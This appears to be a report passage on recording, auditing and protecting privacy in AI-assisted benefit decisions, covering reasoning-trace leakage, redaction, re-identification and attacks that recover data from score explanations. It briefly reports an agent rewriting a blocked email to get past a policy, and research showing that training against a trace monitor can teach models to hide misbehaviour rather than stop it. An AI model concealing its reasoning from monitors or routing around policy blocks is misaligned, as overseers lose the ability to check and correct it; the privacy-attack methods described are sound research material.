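It would therefore be unwise to build a record mainly around the trace. A supplier can change how much a model writes down with any new version, without asking the authorities that use it. The inputs, the output and the official's own reasons are available whatever the model's design.

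### Recording the housing decision

Suppose the council wants to be able to reconstruct its refusal two years later. It would need to capture the following while the case is in progress:

1. The input documents, with their versions. If the claimant sent a corrected payslip on Tuesday, a reviewer has to know whether the model read the old one or the new one. If software extracted the text from a scan, the council should keep the extracted text, because that is what the model read.
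2. The full prompt, including standing instructions that the official never sees. An instruction to "flag any sign of an undeclared partner" could explain a good deal about the recommendation.
3. The exact model version and settings. Some settings are easy to get wrong. If software changes the level of reasoning effort partway through a conversation with one of OpenAI's models, the response still reports the original level, so the council has to log the change itself.
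4. The policy text that the search tool retrieved, word for word. A link is not enough, since the council may have rewritten the page by the time of the appeal.
5. Each tool call, meaning each time the model used another program, such as an income database. The entry needs the query and the result as well as the fact that a call took place.
6. The trace or the trace summary, labelled as what it is, with the number of reasoning tokens. If the model wrote 9,000 tokens and the summary has 200, a reviewer knows how much is missing.
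7. Every draft that the official saw, including discarded ones.
8. What the official did: which documents they opened, what they changed and when.
9. The official's final reasons and the letter to the claimant.

Discarded drafts matter in an audit. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy, rewrites the email and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the final email cannot tell whether the system did its job properly or found a way around the rule. If the council's model first recommended approval and the official then generated another answer, a record of only the second answer would omit the most important event in the case.

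The council should also log any decision about when to involve a person. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes "decision journals" that hold the context, the reasoning trace, the policy conditions, the sources and the human approvals. In its demonstration log from an email-writing agent, a language model judges whether the condition for asking a person has been met, and the entry includes its reason. If a council used a model in this way, those entries would help determine whether an official was meaningfully involved, and so which legal safeguards applied.

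The council can keep a good record by storing the consultant's letter once instead of nine times and referring to it everywhere else by document number and version. This avoids many of the extra copies of the diagnosis that would be hard to justify under data protection law. It works only if the stored document is the one the model received. DWP's letter scanner doesn't meet this condition, because its model reads a redacted version.

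### Why a second run may give a different result

An authority can reproduce a scoring model's output by storing the inputs and running the model again if someone complains. Rerunning a language model may give a different answer, because the model usually assigns a probability to each possible next token and then picks one partly at random, and an early difference of one word can change the rest of the answer. Even without deliberate randomness, small rounding differences on shared computers can change which token is picked when the top candidates are almost equally probable.

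Customers could once reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. Anthropic's newest models accept only the default temperature, and from the October 2026 version of its interface, Anthropic rejects any request that specifies a temperature. Models also vary in how much they reason. Google Cloud's *Thinking* calls model behaviour "non-deterministic" and warns that a model may answer some requests without any reasoning, even with reasoning switched on.

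By the time of an appeal, the supplier may also have withdrawn the model, and the council may have updated the policy pages that its search tool uses. An authority has more control if it runs the model itself. Li and colleagues ran an open-weight model twice on the same security questions, using their own equipment, and got identical text for every question. So repeatable output is possible if an authority keeps the model, software and settings fixed.

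Re-running the model can still be useful when the results differ. If the council ran the housing file 20 times and the model recommended refusal in 11 of them, the claimant would have good evidence that the original recommendation was close to a coin toss. But this would be new evidence about the model's reliability on her file, and could not replace a record of what the official saw on the day. Each run on a hosted model also sends the man's diagnosis to the supplier again.

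### Two ways to structure the record

Researchers have proposed formats for such records, which differ in their basic unit. Nian and colleagues use the action, and say an auditor has to establish what the system did, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They focus mainly on agents, AI systems that take actions such as sending messages or querying databases, but the same questions apply to a benefits system that looks up incomes.

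Their most useful result is about missing fields. Let π be a rule that a machine can check, and let *F* be the set of fields needed to check it. If any field in *F* is missing from every relevant step in the log *L*, then π(*L*) = ⊥, meaning that the log can establish neither compliance nor a violation. Suppose the council requires officials to open the original evidence before refusing a claim. If the software never records which documents an official opened, an auditor cannot tell from the log whether anyone followed the rule, however many entries it contains.

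An authority can therefore decide what to keep by listing the rules it will have to prove it followed and storing the fields those rules need. Many of these fields contain little sensitive data. For example, an entry showing that the official opened document 14 at 10:52 reveals nothing about anyone's health. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how to collect and keep evidence rather than as part of auditability itself. Privacy and auditability conflict less than one might expect for procedural rules, but much more when the dispute is about substance, such as whether a summary misreported the consultant.

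The delay from recording an AI system's actions is unlikely to be an obstacle. Nian and colleagues tested software that checks each action before it happens and writes a protected record of it, and found that it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) starts from claims instead. A TRACE record lists the system's claim, the kind of reasoning it needed, the evidence for it, the tests it passed or failed, what was missing, and the verdict. For the council, the claim would be that the former partner lives in the flat. The neighbour's call would count for it and the new address against it. The missing evidence might be his tenancy agreement, and the verdict might well be to wait and ask for it. Chang and Chang also propose an operating rule that a system may make no lasting change without such a record, so the council's software could not issue the refusal until the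 fields were complete.

This format is much closer to what a tribunal wants than a raw trace, because it separates the evidence from the conclusion and shows the gap between them. But it describes the argument for a decision, which may differ from what happened inside the model. If a language model fills in the fields, someone has to check the record against the file, as with any other generated text. Chang and Chang do not claim that their format makes a model reason better, and they have not yet tested it in a working system. The housing council would probably want both an automatically generated log of actions and, for disputed or adverse decisions only, a record of claims.

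### Who authorised it, and under which rule

A developer's log can be technically complete and still lack information an auditor needs. Suppose the council's log shows that the model queried a tax database for the former partner's income at 10:42, along with the figure it received and the model version. The query ran under a shared software account, so the log does not show which official set the task. It also omits the legal power that allowed the council to look up the income of a man who had claimed nothing, and the version of the guidance that defined a couple. The engineers who built the log might not notice these gaps, because they don't need this information to fix faults.

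Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, found a similar imbalance in what developers and researchers publish about AI agents. They examined 63 public items, 46 of them research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance documents. They counted how many clearly showed each part of the path from an agent's permission to act to a person's chance to challenge the action:

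| What the item clearly showed | Items out of 63 |
|---|---|
| How the agent uses tools | 40 |
| Traces for monitoring | 37 |
| Where a person or policy can stop an action | 6 |
| Whether the checker is independent of the agent | 4 |
| How to undo or repair an action | 2 |
| How an affected person can challenge it | 1 |

Shi and DiFranzo chose items rich in technical detail and looked only at public material. Their counts therefore do not show how many working systems lack these controls, and a government department may well have controls it has never described. The counts do suggest that an authority that adopts a developer's standard logging will get a good account of what the software did but little information about who was entitled to do it.

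Nian and colleagues describe how the audit trail breaks when several programs are involved. One agent hands a task to another, which picks an outside tool, which calls a database. The log attributes the call to the second agent and omits the first, so the auditor cannot trace the request to its origin. In a public authority, the trail has to lead back to an official and the legal power they acted under, because a court cannot hold a program to account.

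The remedy is mostly organisational. The council has to decide which office may authorise an income check and under which rule, and then have the software record the office, the official and the version of the rule with each query. It should do this before the system goes live, because nobody can reliably add the information afterwards.

Not everyone should necessarily see the whole log. Shi and DiFranzo recommend separate views for different readers, all linked to the same action by a common identifier. An auditor would see the permissions and the policy versions. The former partner could learn that the council had looked up his income, under which power, and whom to contact to correct it, without seeing the claimant's payslips.

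## How much personal data do reasoning traces carry, and can it be removed?

An authority can hide a field in a log from staff who don't need it, but a reasoning trace mixes names, illnesses and guesses about people into the same sentences as the argument. In the housing case, suppose the former partner is a Mr Hall, the consultant's letter says he has multiple sclerosis, and the trace includes this sentence: "Mr Hall has multiple sclerosis and probably needs help at home, so he is likely to be staying with the claimant." This may be both the most intrusive sentence in the record and the most useful one to the claimant, who could reply that a care worker visits Mr Hall at his new flat.

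### How the details get in

Personal details usually get into a reasoning trace because the model copies them from its input. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 traces that contained private data and labelled how it had got there. In about 75% of the leaks, the model had restated a single detail, for example by writing that the user's age is 34. In another 17% it had restated several details, and in 7% it had referred to the person by name. The paper compares this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant. A model that has to decide whether to share an age tends to write the age down first.

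Personal data can also come from documents that nobody put in the file. Some systems search a database and add the results to the model's input, and *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (Das, Chintha and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one way personal data reaches a trace. If the council's software searched for earlier claims at the same address, the trace could name a previous tenant whom neither the claimant nor the official had mentioned. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends logging which documents each user's request retrieved, so that the operator can spot searches that go beyond what that user is allowed to see.

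The model can also infer things that no document states, such as Mr Hall's need for help at home. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) gave models short records about several people and asked questions that the records answered only indirectly, such as the age difference between two of them. To rule out lucky guesses, it asked each question in two versions, with one field of the record changed so that the right answer changed too. Without reasoning, most models got both versions right in 2% to 26% of pairs. They did better with reasoning, because they looked up the birth date or diagnosis in the trace and worked out the answer from it. A simple filter would miss the statement that one person is eleven years older than another, because it contains no date or number that the filter would recognise.

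### How often it happens

For their main experiment, Green and colleagues invented 20 people with 26 personal details each and placed a digital assistant in eight situations, such as booking a restaurant or a doctor's appointment. This gave 4,160 questions about whether the assistant should share a particular detail in a particular situation. The researchers told the models to write placeholders instead of real values while reasoning. Seven of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in about 1% of their traces or fewer, and the eighth, DeepSeek-R1, did so in 5%. The share of traces containing at least one real detail ranged from 19% to 78% across the models and was close to half for six of them.

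When the researchers forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the models disclosed less private data in their answers, but the share of traces containing such data rose by about 12 percentage points. A discreet letter could therefore come with a more revealing record of the reasoning behind it. On average, the models also continued reasoning inside the answer in about 6% of cases. An official who pastes such an answer into a letter without reading it closely could send Mr Hall's diagnosis to someone else.

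These questions were all about private details, and the people were invented. Otroshi Shahreza's tests are closer to government work because they include a tax office and a municipal social service, and the data at risk belonged to third parties. Each model received three people's records and a rule that the logged-in user could see only their own. In the four model families that could reason before answering, between 3% and 49% of complete replies contained other people's details in the trace but not in the answer. The choice of model matters a lot. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely disclosed anything in its answers, but half of its replies exposed a protected record once the trace was counted, compared with only 3% for the larger Gemma 4 model.

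An explicit instruction not to repeat personal data while reasoning made no significant difference for any of these models. The users in the experiment were trying to obtain other people's data, which officials working on a case don't usually do. But one of the smaller models, Olmo 3 7B Think, also reproduced protected records in up to 32% of its replies to questions unrelated to personal data.

*Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, March 2026) compared six models, including Claude Opus and OpenAI's o3, with and without step-by-step reasoning. It tested 11 kinds of identifier, from names and job titles to credit card numbers, with 100 trials of each kind. On average, the models repeated the identifier in 52.3% of trials when asked plainly and in 86.3% when told to reason step by step. In the step-by-step trials, they repeated names and other less sensitive identifiers 98%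 of the time, but credit card and social security numbers only 55% of the time. The models seem to treat some data as more sensitive, though not reliably.

The rise of 34 points is better evidence than either average, because the prompts gave the model an identifier and then asked for it, which makes high rates unsurprising. A benefits model that isn't asked for a name might well repeat it less often. However, the researchers counted only verbatim repetition as a leak, not paraphrase, translation or inference, and none of the 11 kinds of data was health data, so the sentence about Mr Hall would have counted only as one leaked name.

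It is also unclear how well these figures apply to the trace summaries that government customers of the leading commercial models receive. Green et al. and Otroshi Shahreza both used open models because their raw traces are readable. A summary is shorter and probably repeats fewer details, but if a dispute is about where Mr Hall lives, a summary of it will almost certainly name him.

### Filters, detectors and judges

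The most obvious remedy is to redact the personal data before anyone stores or releases the trace. Software has to find the data first, and Ahrend and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on the output of their six models.

Pattern rules match text with a characteristic format, such as an @ sign for an email address or a run of 12 to 19 digits for a credit card. Anyone can read the rules and see why they removed something, but they can't distinguish the surname "Hall" from the word for a room. An entity detector is trained on examples to identify names, dates or account numbers. A judge is a second language model that checks whether the output contains personal data. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on word frequencies, which did badly.

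| Method | Share of leaks found | Risk-weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 41% | 0.63 |
| Word-frequency classifier | 32% | 0.31 |
| Entity detector (GLiNER2) | 56% | 0.84 |
| Judge (o4-mini) | 49% | 0.68 |
| Judge (Claude Opus) | 85% | 0.74 |

The risk-weighted score runs from 0 to 1, rising with leaks found and falling with false alarms. It counts a credit card or social security number nine times as heavily as a name. Claude Opus found the most leaks, but GLiNER2 was better at catching the most dangerous ones. A council might reverse these weights, since its traces are full of names and may never contain a credit card number.

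No method was best for every model. Claude Opus scored above 0.99 on the output of two models but only 0.26 on that of DeepSeek-R1, where the simple pattern rules did best with 0.64. The researchers suspect that DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning restates personal details in altered forms that detectors don't recognise. A council that changes its language model would therefore have to retest its redaction software. If a judge runs on a supplier's computers, the council also has to send Mr Hall's diagnosis to another company to find out whether it should have been removed.

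These methods also had an easier task than redaction, because they only had to flag responses that contained personal data, not find every instance of it.

Suppose the council buys a much better detector, one that finds 97% of identifiers, and runs it over 10,000 traces with eight identifiers in each. It would miss 3% of the 80,000 identifiers, or about 2,400. If the misses are independent, about 78% of traces (0.97⁸) would have all eight identifiers removed, and the other 22% would still contain at least one. To get that 22% below 1%, the detector would have to find almost 99.9% of identifiers.

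The misses probably would not be independent, because a detector that fails to recognise an unusual surname is likely to miss it every time. In the extreme case, all 2,400 misses would fall in 300 traces, and nothing would be removed from those traces. Fewer people would be exposed, but they would have no protection, and they might often be people whose names were rare in the detector's training data. The council could not tell from an overall rate of 97% whether the misses were spread across many traces or concentrated in a few.

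The rate may also have been measured on cleaner text than a council has. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested three common types of detector on noisy, informal writing and found serious failures that do not show up on standard benchmarks. The rule-based system failed on unusual formats, the entity detector failed on forms of words it had not seen, and the language model sometimes confused one type of data with another. The call note in the housing case might contain similar writing, such as "nbr at 14 says Halls car there most nites".

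The council could measure how often its redaction misses personal data by having someone read a random sample of redacted traces and count what remains. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* recommends measuring this continuously and auditing who opens the logs. Auditing access matters because redaction will always miss something, and a missed name does less harm when fewer people can open the file.

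### Recognising people without their names

Removing every name from a text may not hide who it is about. In late 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 anonymised interviews with professionals about their use of AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took 24 of the interviews with scientists and linked six to specific scientific works, which revealed the works' authors and in some cases the interviewee. Li needed only a widely available language model with web search and a few prompts.

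Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested whether standard redaction would have helped. They selected 53 interviews from the same collection in which a model had identified the likely interviewee, redacted them with Microsoft's widely used tool Presidio, and had three models try again. The models still identified between 26 and 40 of the 53. The researchers also tested their own method, which uses a model with web search to find the details that identify a person and then rewrites those passages. The models then identified only between 0 and 7, but the rewritten interviews kept only about three quarters of the information that the researchers wanted to preserve.

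With real interviews, nobody can be certain that an identification is right. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, avoided this problem by generating 822 interviews based on real people with public web pages. They then masked names, places and similar terms in 143 interviews where at least one model had already identified the person, which changed less than half a percent of the characters. A single model's average success rate fell only from 75% to 62%, and at least one of the 12 model set-ups still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. The models identified people mostly from ordinary phrasing, such as a job described alongside a project and a period of time.

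These figures are weak evidence of how many benefit claimants a stranger could identify. The researchers chose texts about people with a public profile whom models had already identified, and Mr Hall may have no web page. But the people most likely to recognise him don't need one to do so. If the redacted trace records that a man moved out to be near a clinic and that his car is outside most nights, the neighbour who made the call will recognise him and learn that he is ill.

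Failed attempts to identify someone can also do harm. In *AgentDoxx*, most of the names that the strongest models proposed were wrong, although 89% to 97% of the names they marked as high confidence were right. Someone who gives a leaked trace to a model and believes its first guess might accuse a stranger of benefit fraud.

### When redaction removes the reason

A stricter filter protects people better, but it may delete the fact on which the decision depended. After ordinary redaction, the sentence from the trace might read "[NAME] has [CONDITION] and probably needs help at home, so [NAME] is likely to be staying with [NAME]." A reviewer can see that the model inferred a living arrangement from an illness, but cannot tell whether the illness makes that plausible or who is supposed to be staying with whom. If the filter deletes the whole sentence because it concerns health, the refusal appears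 to be based only on a parked car.

*Where the Evidence Lives* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of loss in simulated business software. In one case, a program should have returned 64 records belonging to customer A but returned 16 belonging to customer B. An engineer diagnosing the fault has to know that the two customers differ, but not who they are. Pattern-based redaction replaced both identities with placeholders, so the repair program could no longer tell whether the records belonged to the right customer, and it did nothing.

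The researchers ran 210 faulty cases. The repair program produced the right output in all of them with the original traces, but in only 140 after pattern-based redaction. With the redacted traces, it missed all 60 faults in which the software had used the wrong customer's records or mixed customers up. Those traces still held customer details in encoded form, for example in an email address inside a notification, and a matching program identified the right customer in 225 of 240 cases. An authority that redacts traces carelessly could therefore lose evidence of faults and still expose the person concerned.

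Pseudonymisation, which replaces each identity with a code and stores the key linking codes to people separately, avoided much of this. When Xu and colleagues used the same code for the same customer throughout a trace, the repair program succeeded in all 210 cases and the matching program identified nobody. The matching result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers designed the codes to cover the same formats that the matching program searched for. The traces also still contained record counts, so an attacker who already knew how many records each customer had could identify the customer in 97 of the 240 cases.

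The council could call Mr Hall "Person B" in the trace, the summary and the call note, and let two named officials hold the key. An auditor could then see that the man in the consultant's letter is the man whose car was outside, without learning his name. The council should use new codes for each case. Xu and colleagues found that codes which stayed the same across cases made it easy to link traces about the same customer, and a council employee could use them to piece together years of Mr Hall's life. New codes make it harder for an auditor to follow one person through several claims, but an auditor with a good reason can ask for the key.

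Replacing names with codes leaves the diagnosis in the trace, and the coded record is still personal data because the council holds the key. The council could keep the full coded trace for reviewers until the appeal period ends and give everyone else a heavily redacted version. The few reviewers who might need to judge the sentence about multiple sclerosis could then still read it.

Redacted text can still provide useful evidence. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) tests a method for identifying which of several AI agents wrote each part of a text. Replacing names, email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders barely affected its accuracy, apart from a small drop in two of the most complex arrangements. The method was used to determine authorship, which does not depend on who the text describes. Before choosing a redaction method, an authority could list the questions its auditors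 are likely to ask and check whether the redacted record still contains the answers.

### Giving the model less to repeat

The council could have an official or a program black out the illness in the consultant's letter before the language model reads it, leaving the new address and the date of the move. The model cannot copy a diagnosis it never received, so this is more dependable than telling it not to reveal private details, which often failed in Otroshi Shahreza's tests.

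A small model on the council's own computers could also black out the personal data. *SALT* (Batra, Tillman and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system called PAPILLON, in which a local model rewrites each request before an outside model sees it. The paper reports that PAPILLON reduced the leakage of personal data to 7.5% while maintaining 85.5% of response quality. If a council uses a hosted model, this would also keep most of the data from ever reaching the supplier.

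This is difficult because someone has to decide what is relevant before anyone has decided the case. Suppose Mr Hall's illness has stopped him driving and he left his car with the claimant when he moved. The diagnosis is then the best evidence in her favour, because it explains why his car is still there after he moved. A model that was not given the diagnosis would be more likely to recommend refusal. The council could replace the name of the illness with the relevant fact, such as "a condition that prevents him from driving". That is still health data, but it reveals less, and an official would have to read the letter first to make the change.

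Removing details before the model answers can also change the result. Green and colleagues replaced every private detail in a finished trace with a placeholder before the model wrote its answer. The models disclosed slightly less that they should have withheld, raising their privacy score by an average of 3 percentage points. But they also withheld more of the details that the task required, and their usefulness fell by 8 points. If the council wants to redact a trace, it should therefore redact the stored copy after the model has finished, so that the redaction cannot affect the recommendation.

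### Training a model to leave the details out

Some researchers try to stop models from writing personal details in the first place. Batra and colleagues propose SALT, a method that adjusts the numbers inside the model. They calculated the average difference in these numbers between cases where the trace leaked private data and cases where it did not, then used it to push the model away from the leaking pattern just before it started to write. The share of traces with inappropriate disclosures fell from 73% to 60% on QwQ-32B and from 39% to 32% on a smaller Llama model. This is a real improvement for a method that needs no retraining, but about four fifths of the leaks remained. SALT also works only if the authority runs the model itself, because suppliers of hosted models don't give customers access to the internal numbers.

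Das and colleagues wrote 350 examples of medical and financial questions with traces that reach an answer without repeating personal details, and trained five open models on them. They also gave the original models a long instruction to use placeholders. A judge model rated the privacy of each trace out of 100. For Llama 3.3 70B, the average rating started at 67 and rose by 25 points with the training and by 13 with the instruction. Some of the stronger models seemed to gain more from the instruction than from the training.

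That last finding depends on the judge. With the instruction, the judge rated the traces of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B about 6 points higher for privacy, but the share of the trace that repeated personal data rose slightly, from 5.0% to 5.8%. Training cut that share almost to zero. This measure can miss personal details or include harmless ones, but a council should still be wary of a privacy score that improves while the model repeats more personal data.

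Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, suspected that models fail to follow privacy instructions in their reasoning traces because they fail to follow any instructions there. So the researchers trained six models to follow instructions unrelated to privacy, such as reasoning in bullet points or in the voice of Albert Einstein. Privacy scores improved in most cases. In a test where the model had to avoid repeating a password and the information it protected, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score rose from 41 to 93 out of 100. But the share of mathematics problems it solved fell from 45% to 28%. These problems were harder than adding up payslips, so a benefits office might lose less accuracy, but it would have to test the model on its own work.

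Training a model on how its trace looks can also make the trace less informative. Puerto and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and others, in which developers penalised a model whenever a monitor found signs of misbehaviour in its trace. This can teach a model to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. Partly to avoid this effect, Puerto and colleagues used a different kind of training and did not train against a monitor. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how much training on its trace a model can undergo before the trace stops being useful for monitoring.

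The same could happen with personal details. Das and colleagues measured only what the models wrote, so it is unclear from their results whether a model stopped using a detail or only stopped mentioning it. Suppose the council's model has learned to leave out health information. It might still infer a need for care from multiple sclerosis, and then conclude that Mr Hall lives with the claimant, but write only that "the evidence suggests a shared household". The trace would appear to protect privacy, but a reviewer would find no sign that the illness played any part, and the claimant would never learn that she should mention the care worker.

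Removing the illness from the input gives the council better evidence than a clean trace does. If the council stores the exact text the model received, it can show that the text didn't include the diagnosis. It still has to check what else it left in, because a neurologist's letter about a man who moved to be near a clinic reveals a good deal about his health without naming the disease.

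## How can an explanation of a score reveal personal data?

The council can also reveal personal data without stating it. When it explains a score in numbers, it calculates those numbers from the facts in the file, and a reader can sometimes use them to work out the facts.

### Six points and an income

Take a simpler scoring model than the council's, one that multiplies each fact about a person by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In such a linear model, a feature attribution is the weight times the difference between the person's value and the average:

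*a* = *w* × (*x* − *m*)

Suppose each euro of monthly income adds 0.02 points to the score, the average monthly income is €1,500, and the explanation assigns 6 points to income. Then 6 = 0.02 × (*x* − 1,500), where *x* is the person's monthly income, so the person earns €1,800 a month. The explanation doesn't include that figure, but anyone who knows the weight and the average can calculate it exactly.

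A letter that explains a score using the claimant's own income reveals nothing new to her, but it would disclose her income if her landlord read it. A benefits model may well count the income of everyone in a household, and a line such as "partner's income: 6 points" would reveal to the claimant what her partner earns.

Keeping the weight and the average secret does not help much, because two claimants can work them out by comparing letters. If one earns €1,600 and sees 2 points, and the other earns €1,700 and sees 4 points, then an extra €100 adds 2 points. The weight is therefore 0.02 and the average is €1,500. The same two letters reveal the weight and average of every other input on which the two people differ, and the claimants could then work out the facts behind a third person's letter.

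*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a systematic review of attacks that use explanations, reports Toma and Kikuchi's finding that an attacker can recover the person's data without error if the model is a linear regression and the SHAP values are exact.

### How the methods calculate an explanation

In most models, the effect of one fact depends on the others, so no fact has a single fixed weight. SHAP therefore averages each fact's effect over the different orders in which the facts can be added. Suppose a model has two inputs, an anonymous tip and irregular earnings. It scores a claim 0.20 with neither, 0.50 with only the tip, 0.30 with only irregular earnings and 0.80 with both. Adding the tip first raises the score by 0.30, and adding it after the irregular earnings raises it by 0.50, so SHAP assigns the tip the average, 0.40. The same method assigns irregular earnings 0.20. The two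 values add up to 0.60, the full difference between 0.20 and 0.80.

Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, give the general formula for input *i* out of *n* inputs:

*s*ᵢ = (1/*n*) × Σ [*f*(*S* and *i*) − *f*(*S*)] / C(*n* − 1, |*S*|)

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs. *f*(*S*) is the model's score when the inputs in *S* have the person's real values and the rest have reference values, such as averages. C(*n* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of sets of the same size as *S*. With 20 inputs, there are more than half a million sets to check for each input, so commercial services usually estimate the result from a sample.

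LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the person's record and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation, and they describe the real model only for records similar to this person's.

A counterfactual explanation method searches for a record that is as close as possible to the person's own but gets a different result. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz et al., 2026) describes several ways to search. Growing Spheres tries random changes at increasing distances until the result flips. NICE finds a similar real person who got the other result and copies that person's values into the record until the result flips. NICE tends to produce more plausible examples, but they contain values from another person's record.

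### Working back to a person's facts

Recovering a person's data from a model's outputs or explanations is called model inversion. Luo and colleagues showed that it also works on models much more complicated than the linear one. Their attacker sends records to a scoring service, receives SHAP values in return and learns how the two are related. The attacker then gets another customer's explanation report, which lists the SHAP values but not the customer's data, and estimates the data from those values.

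They tested this on the explanation tools of Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and IBM, using only 100 queries. An attacker who had data about similar people made estimates that were off by 10% on average. An attacker without such data could still recover at least 30% of the inputs, with an average error of 14%. The inputs that mattered most to the model were the easiest to recover, and they are also the ones a refused claimant most needs to hear about.

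The researchers tested commercial tools on research datasets, not on an agency's data about claimants. An attacker would also need about 100 explanations from the agency, and few people could get that many by submitting real claims. The attack is more plausible if the agency offers an online calculator that explains its results, or if the attacker works at the agency.

Leaving a sensitive fact out of a model's inputs may not keep that fact private. Oksuz and colleagues describe experiments in which Duddu and Boutet inferred race or sex from explanations even when the model had never received that information, because other inputs were correlated with it. A fraud model that does not use ethnicity could therefore still reveal something about a person's ethnicity through the attributions for district and household size.

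### Finding out who was in the training data

In membership inference, the attacker already has a person's record and wants to know whether the developers trained the model on it. If an agency trained its model on past fraud investigations, for example, a yes means the agency once investigated that person.

The attack works because models often fit their training records better than new ones. Training records tend to lie further from the boundary between one result and the other, and a counterfactual explanation gives a rough measure of that distance. Hamdache and colleagues calibrated their attack on about 30 people whose membership they knew, and then needed one explanation per person. They could tell members from non-members with up to 95% accuracy on a dataset with 600 features per record. On census-type income data with 14 features, their success rate with counterfactuals was 49% to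 51%, no better than chance. They attributed this to the small number of features and to a model that performed as well on new people as on its training data.

A benefits model that uses a dozen or two facts about each person is probably more like the income model. But an agency may have only a few thousand investigated cases to train on, and small datasets are easier to attack. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who has no access to the model and only collects the counterfactuals that other people received. The attack's score is the chance that it ranks a random person in the training data above a random person outside it, so 0.5 means guessing. The attack scored close to 0.5 on two large income datasets and, mostly, on 10,000 home-credit records. On COMPAS, a set of 6,172 records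 used to predict reoffending, it scored between 0.60 and 0.69.

Even the COMPAS result would not let an attacker name many people with confidence. When false alarms were limited to 1% of non-members, the attack found between 1% and 3% of members. The researchers also gave it more than 1,400 counterfactuals, a number that a campaign group might collect from refusal letters but a curious neighbour would not.

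### Copying the model

In model extraction, the attacker uses a model's answers to build a copy of it. Explanations greatly reduce the number of queries this takes. Oksuz and colleagues cite an experiment in which a copy of an image classifier reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, which show how sensitive the result is to each input. Reaching that accuracy with answers alone took 1,000 queries. In another experiment, counterfactuals from 1,000 queries were enough to build a copy that agreed with an income model about 93% of the time.

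Extraction mainly threatens the secrecy of the model, but an attacker can also query the copy without limit to help with the other attacks. Someone planning benefit fraud could use it to test which answers keep a claim below the threshold. They would probably struggle to get 1,000 explanations from an agency that sends one with each decision, unless many claimants cooperated. But two letters could be enough to reveal all the weights of a linear model, which is also among the easiest models to explain.

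### When the example is a real person

A counterfactual can reveal someone's data without any calculation. Suppose the council tells a claimant that it would not have sent her claim to review if her details had matched those of a 61-year-old widower in her village who has four children and receives a disability benefit. She may know only one widower of that age with four children in the village, in which case she learns that he receives the benefit. Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022), in *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations*, call this an explanation linkage attack.

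How often this could happen depends on the method. Babaei and colleagues counted how many training records matched each counterfactual exactly:

| Method | COMPAS | Adult income | Home credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a real record (DiCE with a search tree) | 3.45 | 1.22 | 0.81 |
| Copies values from a real record (NICE) | 3.02 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Alters the person's own record (SCFE) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

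A counterfactual poses the greatest danger when it matches exactly one person, because one that matches three people does not point to any one of them. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) measured how often a counterfactual matched exactly one record in an outside dataset. Its own method, which sorts values into bands, had the lowest overall risk of re-identification. Part of that protection depends on the attacker not knowing where the bands begin and end.

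*Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025), a review of 57 studies, distinguishes deliberate attacks from explanations that expose personal data unintentionally. The exposure in the widower's case is unintentional, and it is a realistic risk for a benefits agency because the reader needs only local knowledge, not technical skill. The council can easily avoid it by changing one fact in the claimant's own record, recalculating her score, and telling her that it would have stayed below 0.70 without the neighbour's call.

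### How an attacker gets hold of an explanation

Oksuz and colleagues compared 25 studies, of which 13 dealt with extraction, nine with membership inference and four with inversion (one study covered two of these). They found that studies often used the label "black-box" for attackers with very different kinds of access. They therefore sorted the attacks by how the attacker obtains the explanation, and each of their five routes has a plausible counterpart at a benefits agency:

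| Route | What it could look like at an agency |
|---|---|
| The system explains its answer to the attacker | Someone enters invented households into an online calculator |
| The attacker derives an explanation from the system's answers | The calculator shows only scores, and someone changes one input at a time |
| Another person's explanation reaches the attacker | A letter goes astray, or a hacker copies the case files |
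| The attacker has privileged access | A contractor maintains the scoring model |
| The organisation publishes an explanation of the whole model | The agency releases a simplified version for the public |

An attacker is most likely to get personal data from an explanation sent to someone else. Agencies send out thousands of explanation letters, and claimants show them to advisers, relatives and journalists. Limiting the number of queries doesn't prevent this, because the attacker may need only one letter or one stolen file.

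Oksuz and colleagues therefore call the explanation report itself "sensitive derived data". An agency could easily overlook this, and its engineers may treat a table of attributions as a technical log, keeping it for years and letting the whole team read it. If the agency deletes a claimant's payslips on schedule but keeps the line "income: 6 points" and the model, it has in effect kept a record of her income. In the housing case, even a rough attribution for the neighbour's call would reveal that somebody had reported the claimant.

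The review also proposes a way to measure how much of an attack's success comes from the explanation:

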